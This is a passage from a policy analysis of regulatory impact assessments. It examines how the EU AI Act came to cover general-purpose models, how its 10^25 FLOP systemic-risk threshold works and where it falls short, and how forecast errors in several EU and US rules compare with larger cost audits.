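In the main text of the impact assessment, European Commission officials used "general-purpose" in two other ways, to describe AI as a whole and to name the "general purpose social scoring" they proposed to ban, in which a public authority rates how trustworthy citizens are. They mentioned large models once, arguing for common European rules on the grounds that "advanced models work with billions of parameters" (the numbers that training adjusts), so companies had to be able to expand across borders to compete. The examples of chatbots in their glossary were robots for patients and automated customer service.

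OpenAI had already released GPT-3, a large language model with 175 billion parameters, in mid-2020. But officials noted that most AI systems still followed rules written by programmers, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) says the Commission mostly had in mind models trained for one specific task, such as classifying images.

The proposal therefore regulated each system by its purpose. The maker of a high-risk system would have it certified for one or more specific purposes, so that someone could test how well it served them. Suppose a company sells a language model that can write almost any text. A travel agency uses it to answer customers, a student uses it to summarise books, and an employer uses it to rank job applicants. Only the employer's use is on the high-risk list. The company never intended that use, so it would have to do little more than tell people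 that they are talking to a machine. The employer changed the system's purpose, so it would take on the maker's duties, including documenting training data it has never seen. The proposal's recitals, which explain a law but don't create duties, said that suppliers of "pre-trained models" should cooperate, "as appropriate", with the companies they supplied.

Treating the model itself as high-risk would have worked no better, because its maker would have had to get it certified for every listed high-risk use, including many that no customer planned.

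Officials had planned for technical change, but not for general-purpose models. They wanted the Commission to be able to add uses to the high-risk list by delegated act, and they left technical detail to standards, which are easier to update than laws. They also widened an international definition of AI to cover systems that generate content, such as deepfakes, so ChatGPT would have counted as an AI system from the start. But the Commission could only have added specific uses to the list, so it could not have added a model that can do many tasks.

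The officials had also considered letting each company judge its own system against general criteria. They acknowledged that this might catch risky uses missing from their list, but rejected it because companies would not know whether the law covered them. The next planned chance to correct the law was a review five years after it began to apply, around 2030 on the officials' timetable.

### From the first warnings to the final deal

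Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that several organisations pointed out the gap in a public consultation in August 2021. One was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Uuk is its head of European policy and helped shape the rules that followed. Over the next two years the Council and Parliament produced several versions:

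| Date | Text | Duties for makers of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | Cooperation with customers, "as appropriate" |
| November 2021 | Council draft under Slovenia | None |
| June 2022 | Council draft under France | Some of the high-risk requirements, if customers use the system for a high-risk purpose |
| December 2022 | Council's negotiating position | Much the same, with the details left to a later Commission measure |
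| June 2023 | Parliament's negotiating position | Testing, analysis and general principles for all such models, whatever their use |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Documentation and copyright duties for all, and stricter duties for the most capable models |

Kutterer says the Slovenian draft explicitly excluded general-purpose AI, while Uuk calls the draft the first hint that general-purpose AI needed separate treatment. Both can be right, since a draft has to single out general-purpose AI to exclude it.

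The Council agreed on its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so ministers are very unlikely to have designed it in response. The position still based duties on a system's intended use. Kutterer points out that a company could have avoided the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Parliament was slower, which gave it time to take new developments into account. By January 2023 ChatGPT had more than 100 million users. In June Parliament proposed duties for every maker of a "foundation model", a term that Stanford researchers had coined in 2021 for much the same thing as general-purpose AI.

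Under the final deal, makers must document their models, give the companies that build on them the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of open-source models need only do the last two. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk to society as a whole, such as help with chemical weapons or large cyberattacks. Their makers, open-source or not, must also test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and hacking.

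Amendments don't usually get their own impact assessment, and none of these additions seems to have had one. The reasoning was also hard to follow from outside, since the deal drew on unpublished Commission proposals and Kutterer had to analyse it from a leaked draft. There seems to be no official forecast from that time of what the new duties would cost a company or how many models they would cover.

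### How the threshold works

Lawmakers chose a compute threshold to decide which models pose systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs). A floating-point operation is one simple calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, not the number per second.

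One way to estimate the total uses the size of the model and of its training data. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters:

Training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

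The other method estimates the computation from the hardware. Suppose the company trained this model for 40 days, or about 3.5 million seconds, on 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they might average 35% of their top speed. Multiplying these four numbers also gives 1.2 × 10^25. But an outsider who assumed 28% instead of 35% would get 0.97 × 10^25 and conclude that the model was below the threshold.

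Companies often keep their own figures secret. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, uses these two methods where it can. For other models, it estimates the training computation from their scores on benchmark tests. That is reasonable for a rough count, but it can't show whether the threshold works, because it assumes the same link between computation and capability that the threshold relies on. An unusually efficient model, for example, would appear to have used more computation than it did.

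The threshold therefore depends on two assumptions. One is that models trained with more computation can do more, which has generally been true. The other is that more capable models are more dangerous to society. Kutterer lists this connection among the deal's unresolved problems.

### A fast-growing group of models

Lawmakers seem to have published no forecast of how many models would cross the threshold, so there is no prediction to check. The best substitute is the number of models above it just before the Act entered into force. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), only one model available in the EU in July 2024, Inflection-2, had officially been reported as above the threshold. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above it, and there may have been a handful more.

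Epoch AI later counted 33 publicly disclosed models. The count is undated but probably from 2025, because Epoch AI describes Google's video generator Veo 2 as recent. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts the number to the end of 2028. It estimates how much computing power will be available for AI and what share will go to training, then divides that share among models of different sizes as it was divided from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI has also projected the number of models above 10^26.

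| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024, available in the EU | 4, perhaps a handful more | None known |
| February 2025 | – | 1 (Grok-3) |
| Epoch AI's count, probably 2025 | 33 | – |
| Start of 2027, projected | – | About 30 |
| End of 2028, forecast (90% interval) | 103–306 | 45–148 |
| Start of 2030, projected | – | Over 200 |

Any expectation in Brussels that the strictest rules would apply to only a handful of models was out of date within about a year. Under the forecast, the number of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations would grow another three to nine times by the end of 2028. The true number could be higher, because the forecast's database includes only notable models.

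The two sets of projections are consistent. If the number of models above 10^26 grows at a steady rate from 30 at the start of 2027 to 200 three years later, it will be about 106 at the end of 2028, well inside the forecast range. But both rely on Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

American rules set the threshold ten times higher than the EU's. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, one month before the release of Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have crossed that threshold. California also uses 10^26 in its 2025 law on frontier AI. In 2028 this threshold would cover almost half as many models as the EU's. If Epoch AI's projection is right, about as many models will be above 10^26 at the start of 2027 as were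 above 10^25 in its earlier count, so raising the EU threshold tenfold would delay the growth in the number of covered models by roughly a year and a half.

The numbers matter because the Commission's AI Office has to supervise these models. It employs more than 125 people, according to Uuk, and many of them do other work. The workload won't grow as fast as the number of models, since one company may make several and old ones go out of use. But the Commission planned the office's size in 2024, when there were perhaps ten such models to supervise.

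### What the threshold misses

Improvements in chips and training methods make the threshold of 10^25 operations less accurate in different ways. Cheaper chips let more companies afford that much computation, so the threshold covers a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. Better training methods let a company reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a very capable model may stay below the threshold. For example, if the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a company could match a 2023 model that took 4 × 10^25 operations with only 5 × 10^24 in 2026, half the threshold. Raising the threshold would exclude more ordinary models but also miss more of the capable ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

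Extra computation at the time of use also weakens the measure. Since 2024 companies have sold "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. These models can often solve harder problems if they run for more steps, but those steps don't count towards the threshold because they come after training. In 2021 officials wrote that "the vast majority" of machine learning's energy consumption occurred during training. They were discussing environmental effects, but a threshold for training compute rests on a similar assumption, that what matters about a model happens before its release. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

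Companies can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Suppose the model with 200 billion parameters writes 2 trillion tokens of text, and a company uses them to train a model with 10 billion parameters. The Act's recitals count the computation spent on producing artificial training data, so both steps matter:

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
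| Large model writes the text | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) | 8.0 × 10^23 |
| Small model trains on it | 6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^12) | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Total | | 9.2 × 10^23 |

The total is less than a tenth of the threshold. The small model would not match the large one at everything, but it could acquire much of the large model's skill at the tasks the text covers.

Nobody seems to have measured how many capable models stay below the threshold for these reasons. These models are also the hardest to count, because Epoch AI's database is more likely to leave out models that took less computation.

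### A first filter that the Commission can change

Defenders of the threshold can reply that it was meant only as a first filter. Models above it are presumed to pose systemic risk, but a company can contest this by showing that its model does not. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the strictest group, based on its benchmark results, its size, the kinds of data it handles or how widely people use it. Under the December 2023 draft, a model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU was presumed to have a wide reach. A panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to dangerous models. If the threshold becomes outdated, the Commission can change it by delegated act, without a new law.

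The Commission's power to designate models below the 10^25 threshold is a good response to the complaint that the number is arbitrary, but it is less effective at catching capable models that fall below it. A company whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission itself. For a model below it, officials have to notice the model, test it and defend their decision against the company. The other criteria for designating a model are also vaguer. In 2024 *Training Compute Thresholds* called the compute threshold the most concrete way of identifying these models. In practice, the threshold may therefore identify most of them.

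### Whether ChatGPT overtook the Act

Uuk argues that the EU's legislative process worked as it should, because lawmakers noticed the AI Act's gap on general-purpose AI and filled it before the law took effect. Uuk considers it incomplete to say, as critics of the EU often do, that ChatGPT made the Act obsolete before it was finished.

The 2021 assessment failed as a forecast because officials did not predict that the law would need to cover general-purpose AI, which reached 100 million users less than two years later. Few such products existed at the time, which partly excuses the omission, but officials already knew about models with billions of parameters, and the first objections came within four months. The EU's single law for gene, cell and tissue therapies worked better after a similar surprise.

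The dates support Uuk's claim that ChatGPT didn't reveal the problem. The consultation took place 15 months before ChatGPT launched, and France's draft came out five months before. The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, included rules for general-purpose models.

But the correction depended a lot on luck. By December 2022 the Council had settled on rules that companies could have avoided by changing their terms of service. If Parliament had been ready at the same time, the two might have agreed on a law close to the Council's text within months. Parliament took half a year longer, during which ChatGPT spread, and Uuk accepts that ChatGPT made the gap "politically impossible to ignore". A similar surprise in 2025 would have come too late for the negotiations, and the Commission could have responded only by using its delegated acts or proposing a new law.

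Because the correction came late, officials apparently did not estimate the cost of the general-purpose rules, which companies already follow. They did estimate the cost of the high-risk rules, which do not apply yet.

Evidence on those rules is only starting to appear. Nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that companies can use to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can evaluate models, order them off the market and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the rules will not have covered every model for a full year until August 2028.

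## Errors that recur, and how they compare with larger audits

Officials seem to have made no forecast for the general-purpose AI rules. For the other seven sets of rules, there is at least one important prediction to compare with what happened:

| Rules | Main forecast | Outcome | Direction of the miss | Likely cause | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | €2.3 billion saved a year; 4,000 breach reports | Saving unknown; about 121,000 reports | Reports far too low | Officials extrapolated from one regulator's count | A law firm counted reports; nobody measured the saving |
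| Data retention | Industry: over €150 million a year for one large operator; officials: no breach of fundamental rights | Britain repaid its whole industry about €18 million a year; the EU Court annulled the law | Industry's cost probably far too high; legal forecast wrong | Industry priced a broader draft; officials barely analysed privacy | Four governments recorded repayments |
| Roaming | 123 million GB of data in 2017 | About 180 million GB in the first year | Too low | Data use grew faster than officials assumed | Regulators measured growth; the total is an estimate |
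| Gene, cell and tissue therapies | 17 to 76 applications in five years | 10 in four and a half years | Too high | Development took longer than assumed | The Commission counted |
| Diagnostic tests | Certificate in 10–15 weeks | Over six months, often more than a year | Far too short | Nobody compared the workload with certifiers' capacity | Regular surveys of notified bodies |
| US engineered plants | 5–10 plants freed a year; $8.3 million saved | About 23 exempt plants a year; saving unknown | Plants too low | Officials used petitions as a stand-in | A court filing gave the count; nobody measured the saving |
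| AI Act, high-risk systems | Over half of firms using AI by 2023; standards ready by April 2025 | 8% of firms; standards unfinished in November 2025 | Use far too high; standards too early | Broad survey definition; drafting overlapped with negotiations | Eurostat measured use; nobody can measure costs yet |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | None | Lawmakers added duties during negotiations | Missed entirely | Officials regulated AI by its intended use | Epoch AI counts models; nobody has measured costs |

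All six of the scored forecasts fall outside the 25% tolerance band. Officials underestimated the number of breach reports, the amount of roaming data, the wait for certificates and the number of exempt plants, and overestimated the number of applications for new therapies and the number of firms using AI. None of the six is a forecast of compliance costs. Where officials forecast costs or savings, either nobody has measured the result or the duties do not apply yet.

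Six misses out of six cannot be read as a general error rate, because the rules are not a random sample. Seven of the eight sets of rules are European, and two belong to the same law. Each assessment also contains dozens of forecasts, and a different selection would change the tally. For example, officials predicted that 75% of diagnostic tests would need an outside check for the first time, and a later estimate was 72%. They were also close on the share of police requests that a year of phone records would cover, and on how many companies would ask for scientific advice about new therapies.

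### Which errors appear in several cases

| Error | Where it appears | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers changed the text after the assessment | All seven European sets of rules | US engineered plants |
| Officials asserted benefits that nobody measured | GDPR, data retention, diagnostic tests, US engineered plants, high-risk AI | Roaming |
| Averages or omissions hid the expensive cases | GDPR, diagnostic tests, high-risk AI | Roaming |
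| The law or its evidence reflected the technology of the time | Data retention, therapies, general-purpose AI | Roaming |
| Officials estimated scope before lawmakers had settled the definition | GDPR, data retention, high-risk AI | Diagnostic tests |
| Officials assumed that standards or certifiers would be ready | Diagnostic tests, high-risk AI | Therapies |
| Officials borrowed a market forecast from research firms | High-risk AI | Roaming |

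The most common problem is that the text changed after the forecast was made, which is hardly the officials' fault and did not always make the forecast worse. The lower caps that lawmakers chose for roaming offset more than half the cost of the unexpected traffic. In the GDPR, lawmakers rewrote the conditions for appointing a data protection officer so thoroughly that comparing the forecast with the outcome means little. The American plant rule did not have this problem because APHIS published its analysis together with the final rule.

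Officials understandably described benefits such as privacy, solved crimes and reliable tests in words, because these have no price. But they also did little to ensure that these benefits could be measured later. APHIS promised that protection against plant pests would not fall, yet did not require developers of exempt plants to report anything. The benefit of roaming rules was easier to measure because customers could see it on their phone bills and regulators were already collecting prices.

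An outdated picture of the technology did more harm when the legal text followed it closely. The Data Retention Directive placed its duties on phone and internet companies, so it missed messages sent through apps. The therapies law covered gene, cell and tissue products, so it still applied after the shift to gene therapy, although the rules on genetically modified organisms caused delays. Roaming shifted from mostly calls to mostly data, but lawmakers had capped the price of both before data use grew rapidly.

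Only two of the eight sets of rules needed new certifiers or standards, and both ran late. In each case officials let two steps overlap although the second depended on the first. Makers of diagnostic tests could not get certificates until authorities had approved the notified bodies. The AI standards could not be finished until lawmakers had settled the text. The therapies law avoided this problem because companies apply to an agency that already existed. It is a weak counterexample, though, because the agency received only ten applications in four and a half years and never faced a queue.

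Officials could forecast the scope of the diagnostics rules well because their own proposal defined the risk classes, and industry could sort its existing tests into them. For the AI Act, no one had yet decided which uses to list when officials estimated that 5% to 15% of uses would be high-risk.

For roaming, officials tested individual operators as well as the average. The test showed that a small group would need protection, but it did not identify the right countries. The diagnostics assessment gave an average cost per test but none per manufacturer. The AI Act's assessment does not include the cost of setting up a quality management system in any total.

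Borrowed market forecasts were a problem only in the AI Act assessment, where two research firms' figures for the same market differed by a factor of two. Officials also relied on a consultancy, TERA, for roaming, but it estimated the cost of carrying a gigabyte, which is much better defined than "the AI market".

Another error, in several of the assessments, was to use the nearest available number when officials lacked the one they needed. They forecast breach reports for the whole EU from 319 reports to one British regulator, the number of exempt plants from the number of petitions, and roaming balances from three-year-old traffic data. Each law changed the behaviour that these figures measured. The duty to report led to more reports, the easier procedure attracted people who would never have used the harder one, and customers used their phones more once surcharges ended.

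### The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act

The European Commission's impact assessments for two other EU laws relied heavily on assumed benefits. The Digital Services Act sets rules for how online platforms deal with illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act restricts the conduct of "gatekeepers", the largest platforms. *Better Law-Making and Evaluation for the EU Digital Rulebook* (Bassini, Maggiolino and de Streel, 2025), written for the European think tank CERRE, examines the reasoning in the assessments of both laws and of the GDPR but does not measure outcomes. Amazon, Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in showing that regulation is costly, supported the project, but any reader of the assessments can check most of the gaps it describes.

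For the Digital Services Act, the Commission argued that a single set of rules would increase people's trust in online services, which would increase demand and, in turn, GDP and employment. It calculated the effect of demand on GDP and employment with an input-output model, a table of how much each industry buys from the others. If online sales rise by a given amount, the table shows how much extra business goes to warehouses, manufacturers and their suppliers. It cannot show that the law will raise online sales, and the Commission acknowledged that its figures depended on the assumption that it would.

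The argument for the Digital Markets Act has more steps. Fairer rules would increase competition, competition would increase research spending, research would produce innovation, and innovation would bring growth. The Commission also assumed that gatekeepers would shift some of their spending from buying other companies to research. Bassini and colleagues found no clear reason for that shift, and they note that economists still disagree about whether more competition leads to more innovation. An argument with this many steps is fragile even if each step is plausible. If four steps each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of one another, all four would hold only 24% of the time.

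The cost estimates also had gaps. The Commission estimated what it would cost firms to comply with the Digital Services Act, but not what differences between national laws were already costing each firm, so it could not show that compliance would cost less than those differences did. Officials did attempt that comparison in the GDPR assessment, though with poor data. For the Digital Markets Act, the Commission left out the cost of following the new rules on top of the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and national laws.

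Bassini and colleagues also conclude that the Commission greatly underestimated the cost of complying with the GDPR. Part of their evidence is the number of registered data protection officers, which is a poor measure of cost. They argue more convincingly that the assessment compared the new law with the old one and ignored the cost of restricting data collection, which economists have since found to be considerable. They are less demanding about benefits, calling the GDPR's advantages "undisputed" without putting a figure on them.

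### Audits of many rules

The largest body of evidence on forecasts comes from American environmental and workplace rules. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared forecasts of direct costs with later estimates for 28 rules, including a few from outside the United States. Using the same 25% tolerance band, they found that the forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

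In an earlier draft covering 25 rules, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), the same authors showed where the errors came from. They scored the quantity of pollution or exposure that each rule removed separately from the cost per unit removed:

| Forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity removed | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Unit cost | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
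| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

(The draft's abstract gives six underestimates of total cost, but the table has two. Six is the number for unit cost.)

Rules often removed less pollution than regulators expected, either because there was less to remove or because firms did not comply. Under OSHA's rule on coke ovens, for example, companies spent far less than OSHA had forecast, largely because many did not fully comply, although each unit of reduction cost more than expected. In a cost audit, this counts as an overestimate, even though the rule also achieved less than expected.

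Rules that used prices or tradable permits instead of prescribing a method also account for many of the overestimated unit costs. Harrington and colleagues found that regulators had overestimated the unit cost of seven of the eight such rules among the 25. For the other 17, the forecast was too high for five, too low for six and accurate for six. Rules based on prices or permits are a tiny share of all regulation, but economists like to study them, and permit prices give them a figure to check.

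The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) is a larger review of 47 rules that five agencies issued between 1976 and 1995. According to Simpson's *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), 40 of these rules had comparable figures, and the forecasts were too high for 16, too low for 12 and accurate for 12. The review is not fully independent of the work of Harrington and colleagues, which supplied nine of its studies.

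Simpson, an economist at the EPA, also summarises smaller European reviews. The most accurate forecasts came from the Netherlands, where the total forecast cost of eight environmental rules was 13% above the later estimate. Only one of the eight forecasts was at least twice the later estimate. The researchers credited good national statistics for this accuracy.

More recently, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, looked at 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 major EPA rules. They could compare total costs for only three rules and unit costs for eight, and they found no general tendency to forecast too high or too low. The table puts their unit costs beside the other audits:

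| Audit | Rules compared | Too high | Accurate or unclear | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, total cost | 28 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Office of Management and Budget | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| UK review, 2006 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Review of EU environmental laws, 2006 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Fraas and colleagues, unit cost | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The main contribution of Fraas and colleagues is a list of what went wrong. Firms complied with 10 of the 13 rules in ways the EPA had not expected. For instance, the EPA expected most long-distance locomotives to have their engines rebuilt within ten years to meet a new emission standard, but only 6% did, possibly because railways put off the expensive work. The EPA also misjudged the baseline for eight rules, paid too little attention to new technology for six, and changed four after finishing its analysis.

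These audits have selection problems too. Researchers study rules they have data on, and half of the 28 studies in the 2021 review concern power plants, which must report their operations in detail. Many authors also had ties to the agency they were judging. Two of the 2021 review's three authors work at the EPA, and the EPA helped pay for the 1999 draft.

As with the audited rules, forecasts for the technology laws were usually further off on quantity than on unit cost, where both are known. The number of breach reports under the GDPR was about 30 times the forecast, while each report probably cost less than expected. But the American agencies mostly overestimated quantities, while the officials behind the technology laws often underestimated them.

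The audits contain few errors about readiness, the most damaging kind in the diagnostics and AI rules. One reason is that most environmental rules require firms to cut emissions, not to have a certifier approve a product before sale. Another is that a cost audit can count a delay as a saving. The EPA's analysis of a 1992 rule on testing car exhausts assumed a national programme covering 56 million vehicles, but only four states had started the programme by 1999. Motorists elsewhere paid nothing, so total spending was low. An audit of spending alone would likewise have counted the postponed deadlines for diagnostic tests as savings.

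Benefit forecasts have had less scrutiny than cost forecasts. Resources for the Future, the research institute that also published the 1999 draft, compared forecast and actual benefits for 22 environmental rules or requirements. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours less regulation, the forecasts were at least 25% too high for 10, roughly accurate for 6 and too low for 6. This is a better record than that of the technology laws, which have hardly any benefit forecasts to check.

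### When an overestimate is not a bias

In every audit in the table, cost forecasts were too high more often than too low. Simpson argues, for two statistical reasons, that this doesn't mean officials should lower every cost forecast.

The first recurring error comes from multiplying uncertain numbers. Suppose a rule could cover anything from 0 to 1,000 firms and cost each of them anything from €0 to €1,000, with every value equally likely. The best forecast of the total cost is 500 firms times €500, or €250,000. But the true total will be lower about 60% of the time, because a few very expensive outcomes, in which both numbers are high, raise the average. An official whose forecasts are right on average will therefore overestimate the cost in most cases.

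The second concerns the score, which is the forecast cost divided by the actual cost and can make unbiased forecasts look too high on average. Suppose a rule will cost either €50 million or €150 million, with equal probability, and officials forecast the average, €100 million. The forecast scores 2 if the cost turns out to be €50 million and 0.67 if it is €150 million. The average score is 1.33, which looks like a tendency to overestimate by a third, although the forecast was unbiased.

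Simpson also tested for bias by fitting a line through the forecasts and outcomes of 18 rules. If forecasts are right on average, the line should have a slope of 1 and pass through zero. The slope was 0.95, with a standard error of 0.08, and the line passed close to zero, so the data gave no reason to think that officials tended to forecast too high or too low. The evidence is modest because only one of the 18 was an EPA rule, and rules with good figures may also have had more careful forecasts. The individual scores ranged from 0.21 to 11.2. On this evidence, the forecasts were inaccurate but not biased, so lowering them all by the same percentage would not make them accurate.

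The argument about scores is less relevant to the technology laws because it applies to averages over many forecasts, and it makes no sense to average a count of breach reports with a waiting time for certificates.

### Innovation, firms and officials

Missed innovation is the most popular explanation for high cost forecasts, and there are good examples. When the United States required power plants to emit less sulphur dioxide, analysts expected scrubbers to remove 80–85% of the gas from the smoke, but they removed about 95%. Some plants also found they could burn a mixture with 40% low-sulphur coal, though analysts had expected a limit of 5%. Sometimes the innovation is simple. American regulators once estimated that a limit on a chemical in beef would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. After the limit took effect, farmers changed their practices and had to destroy three.

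Innovation can also fall short of what a forecast assumes. The EPA expected large amounts of ethanol made from grasses and farm waste to help fuel suppliers meet a 2010 rule on renewable fuels. The industry could not produce it on that scale, so suppliers had to use other biofuels. Fraas and colleagues conclude that this probably made the rule more expensive than forecast. Harrington and colleagues add that some of the cost reductions attributed to innovation are due to delay. Opponents often hold up a rule for years, during which firms find cheaper methods, and the original forecast might have been about right if the rule had applied at once.

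Among the technology laws, only roaming clearly fits this explanation, because the cost of carrying a gigabyte fell from about €4.00 to around €0.50 in less than ten years. Elsewhere, innovation mainly changed what the law had to deal with. Messaging apps, gene therapies and general-purpose AI made some of the rules officials had written less relevant, rather than cheaper to obey. Lowering every cost forecast to allow for innovation would not have fixed that problem.

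Firms have an obvious reason to exaggerate the cost of a rule they oppose. Simpson cites a 1997 study of 12 environmental and workplace rules, in which industry's forecast was more than double the later cost in 11 cases. Harrington and colleagues explain that firms can also overestimate without meaning to. Before a rule is final, a firm has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way of complying, so it quotes the price of equipment already on sale. These figures can influence the official forecast, since agencies get much of their data from industry. Firms also complain loudly when an agency's estimate is too low and rarely when it is too high, so the errors left uncorrected tend to be overestimates.

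Among the technology laws, data retention gives the clearest sign that industry overstated its costs. Officials doubted industry's figures, and the repayments suggest that they were right. For diagnostic tests, the cost estimates came from 11 manufacturers through their trade association, but there are no figures on what makers later paid to show whether the estimates were inflated. The British government complained that the Commission had left costs out of its GDPR assessment, but the Commission did not change the saving it had published.

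Officials who want their rule to pass have the opposite incentive, to underestimate its cost. The Office of Management and Budget reported in 1998 that industry representatives and think tanks believed government estimates were too low. Harrington and colleagues rejected this as a general explanation, at least for the EPA and OSHA, because underestimates of total cost were rare in their data. They point out that American agencies have reasons to estimate high, since a company can challenge a rule in court and an agency that underestimated the cost may have trouble defending it. EPA staff therefore sometimes deliberately calculate an upper limit.

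The Commission, by contrast, has to persuade Parliament and the Council to adopt its proposals, and a low cost estimate helps. Its assessments of the GDPR and the AI Act both contain choices that made the proposal look cheaper. Officials left the most expensive new duties out of the GDPR's net saving, and they came close to subtracting the same business-as-usual costs twice in the AI Act. These choices are consistent with a wish to understate costs but don't prove one. The AI Act calculation also includes the cost of 100 sets of paperwork for a company that sells one product to many customers. That error makes the law look more expensive, and an official trying to hide costs would have had reason to fix it.

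## Ways to correct forecasts in AI rules

If the audits are right, officials will go on making forecasts that are inaccurate but not biased, and better methods will remove only some of the errors. Governments can correct the rest only once a law applies. In 2010 the technology policy researchers McCray, Oye and Petersen used the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that commit to revising a rule when better knowledge arrives and also work to produce that knowledge. American air quality standards come close to this, because the law requires the EPA to review them every five years and the agency funds research on how air pollution harms people.

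Most reviews look at one rule at a time, usually to cut its cost. Wiener and Ribeiro propose that governments compare forecasts with outcomes for large, representative samples of rules, so that officials also learn to forecast better. In later work with Lori Bennear, Wiener distinguished rules that adjust automatically from rules that an official may choose to adjust. A tax threshold that rises with inflation adjusts automatically. It is predictable, but it can respond only to inflation.

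Lawmakers can use several tools to build this kind of correction into a law. Most of these tools make it harder for companies to plan, because a company that needs three years to develop a product can't be sure which rules will apply when it is finished. They also give lobbyists more chances to influence the law.

### Forecasts with a measure attached

The easiest correction is to publish each forecast with the quantity that would confirm or refute it, the source of the data and the date of the check. Gibson and Kenche (2024), in *Are regulations achieving their objectives?*, recommend that every impact assessment include such a plan, along with the outside factors likely to affect the result, the data that someone must start collecting, and the events that should trigger an earlier review, such as a change in technology. Britain already expects a monitoring plan, but the Regulatory Policy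 Committee rated more than one in five as weak or very weak. The European Commission quantifies effects too rarely to check its original estimates against its later evaluations, according to a study for the European Parliament that Gibson and Kenche quote.

Reviewers can also measure the wrong thing. Officials reviewing Britain's 5p charge for single-use plastic bags counted rising sales of thicker "bags for life" as a success. Each of those bags does more environmental damage than a single-use bag, so the rise might have been a sign of failure. The Regulatory Policy Committee rated the review not fit for purpose. The review also came too late, in May 2021, three months after the government had decided to double the charge and extend it to small shops.

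Publishing a measure doesn't change anyone's legal duties, so it doesn't make the law less certain. The other tools depend on it. Without a published measure, officials end up like those at USDA, who in 2026 were still asking developers what a 2020 rule had cost them.

### Reviews that fall due and don't happen

A review clause requires an authority to re-examine a law by a set date. Britain's formal requirements are among the strictest. Since 2015, ministers who make detailed regulations have had to include a duty to review them, generally within five years, or publish their reasons for leaving it out.

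Departments have completed fewer than 40% of these reviews on time since 2018. In 2023 the National Audit Office found 63 overdue in the environment department alone. That year another watchdog reported that 82% of environmental regulations had no published review, though some of those were not yet due. Gibson and Kenche give no national total of reviews due and completed. They found that only Australia publishes a list of its government's outstanding reviews.

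They give three reasons why reviews are overdue: ministers and civil servants build careers on new measures, a review is never urgent, and it may expose a colleague's mistake. Departments also face no penalty for missing a review. Someone could in principle take a department to court, but hardly anyone has both the money and a reason to. In March 2023 the environment secretary admitted that the backlog was unacceptable and promised to try to clear it by the end of 2024. Gibson chairs the Regulatory Policy Committee, which examines these reviews, so he has an interest in more of them, but the audit office's count supports his account. According to the committee, even completed reviews very rarely lead to changes.

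Australia completes close to 100% of its required reviews. Its Office of Impact Analysis publishes the names of late departments, and the Prime Minister follows up with the ministers responsible. But Australia also requires far fewer reviews than Britain. They are compulsory mainly for regulations that have a substantial or widespread effect on the economy or were adopted without an adequate impact assessment. Fewer reviews are easier to complete, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in completion rates is due to the Prime Minister.

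The EU's "evaluate first" principle requires the Commission to evaluate a law before proposing to change it. Compliance rose from 72% in 2021 to almost 90% in 2022. However, the Commission produced only 8 stand-alone evaluations in 2022, compared with 70 impact assessments. It often evaluates the existing law in the same document that argues for amending it, when officials already have a view about what is wrong with the law.

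American agencies reviewed several hundred rules after President Obama ordered them to in 2011, but few of the rules they issued afterwards included a plan for later review.

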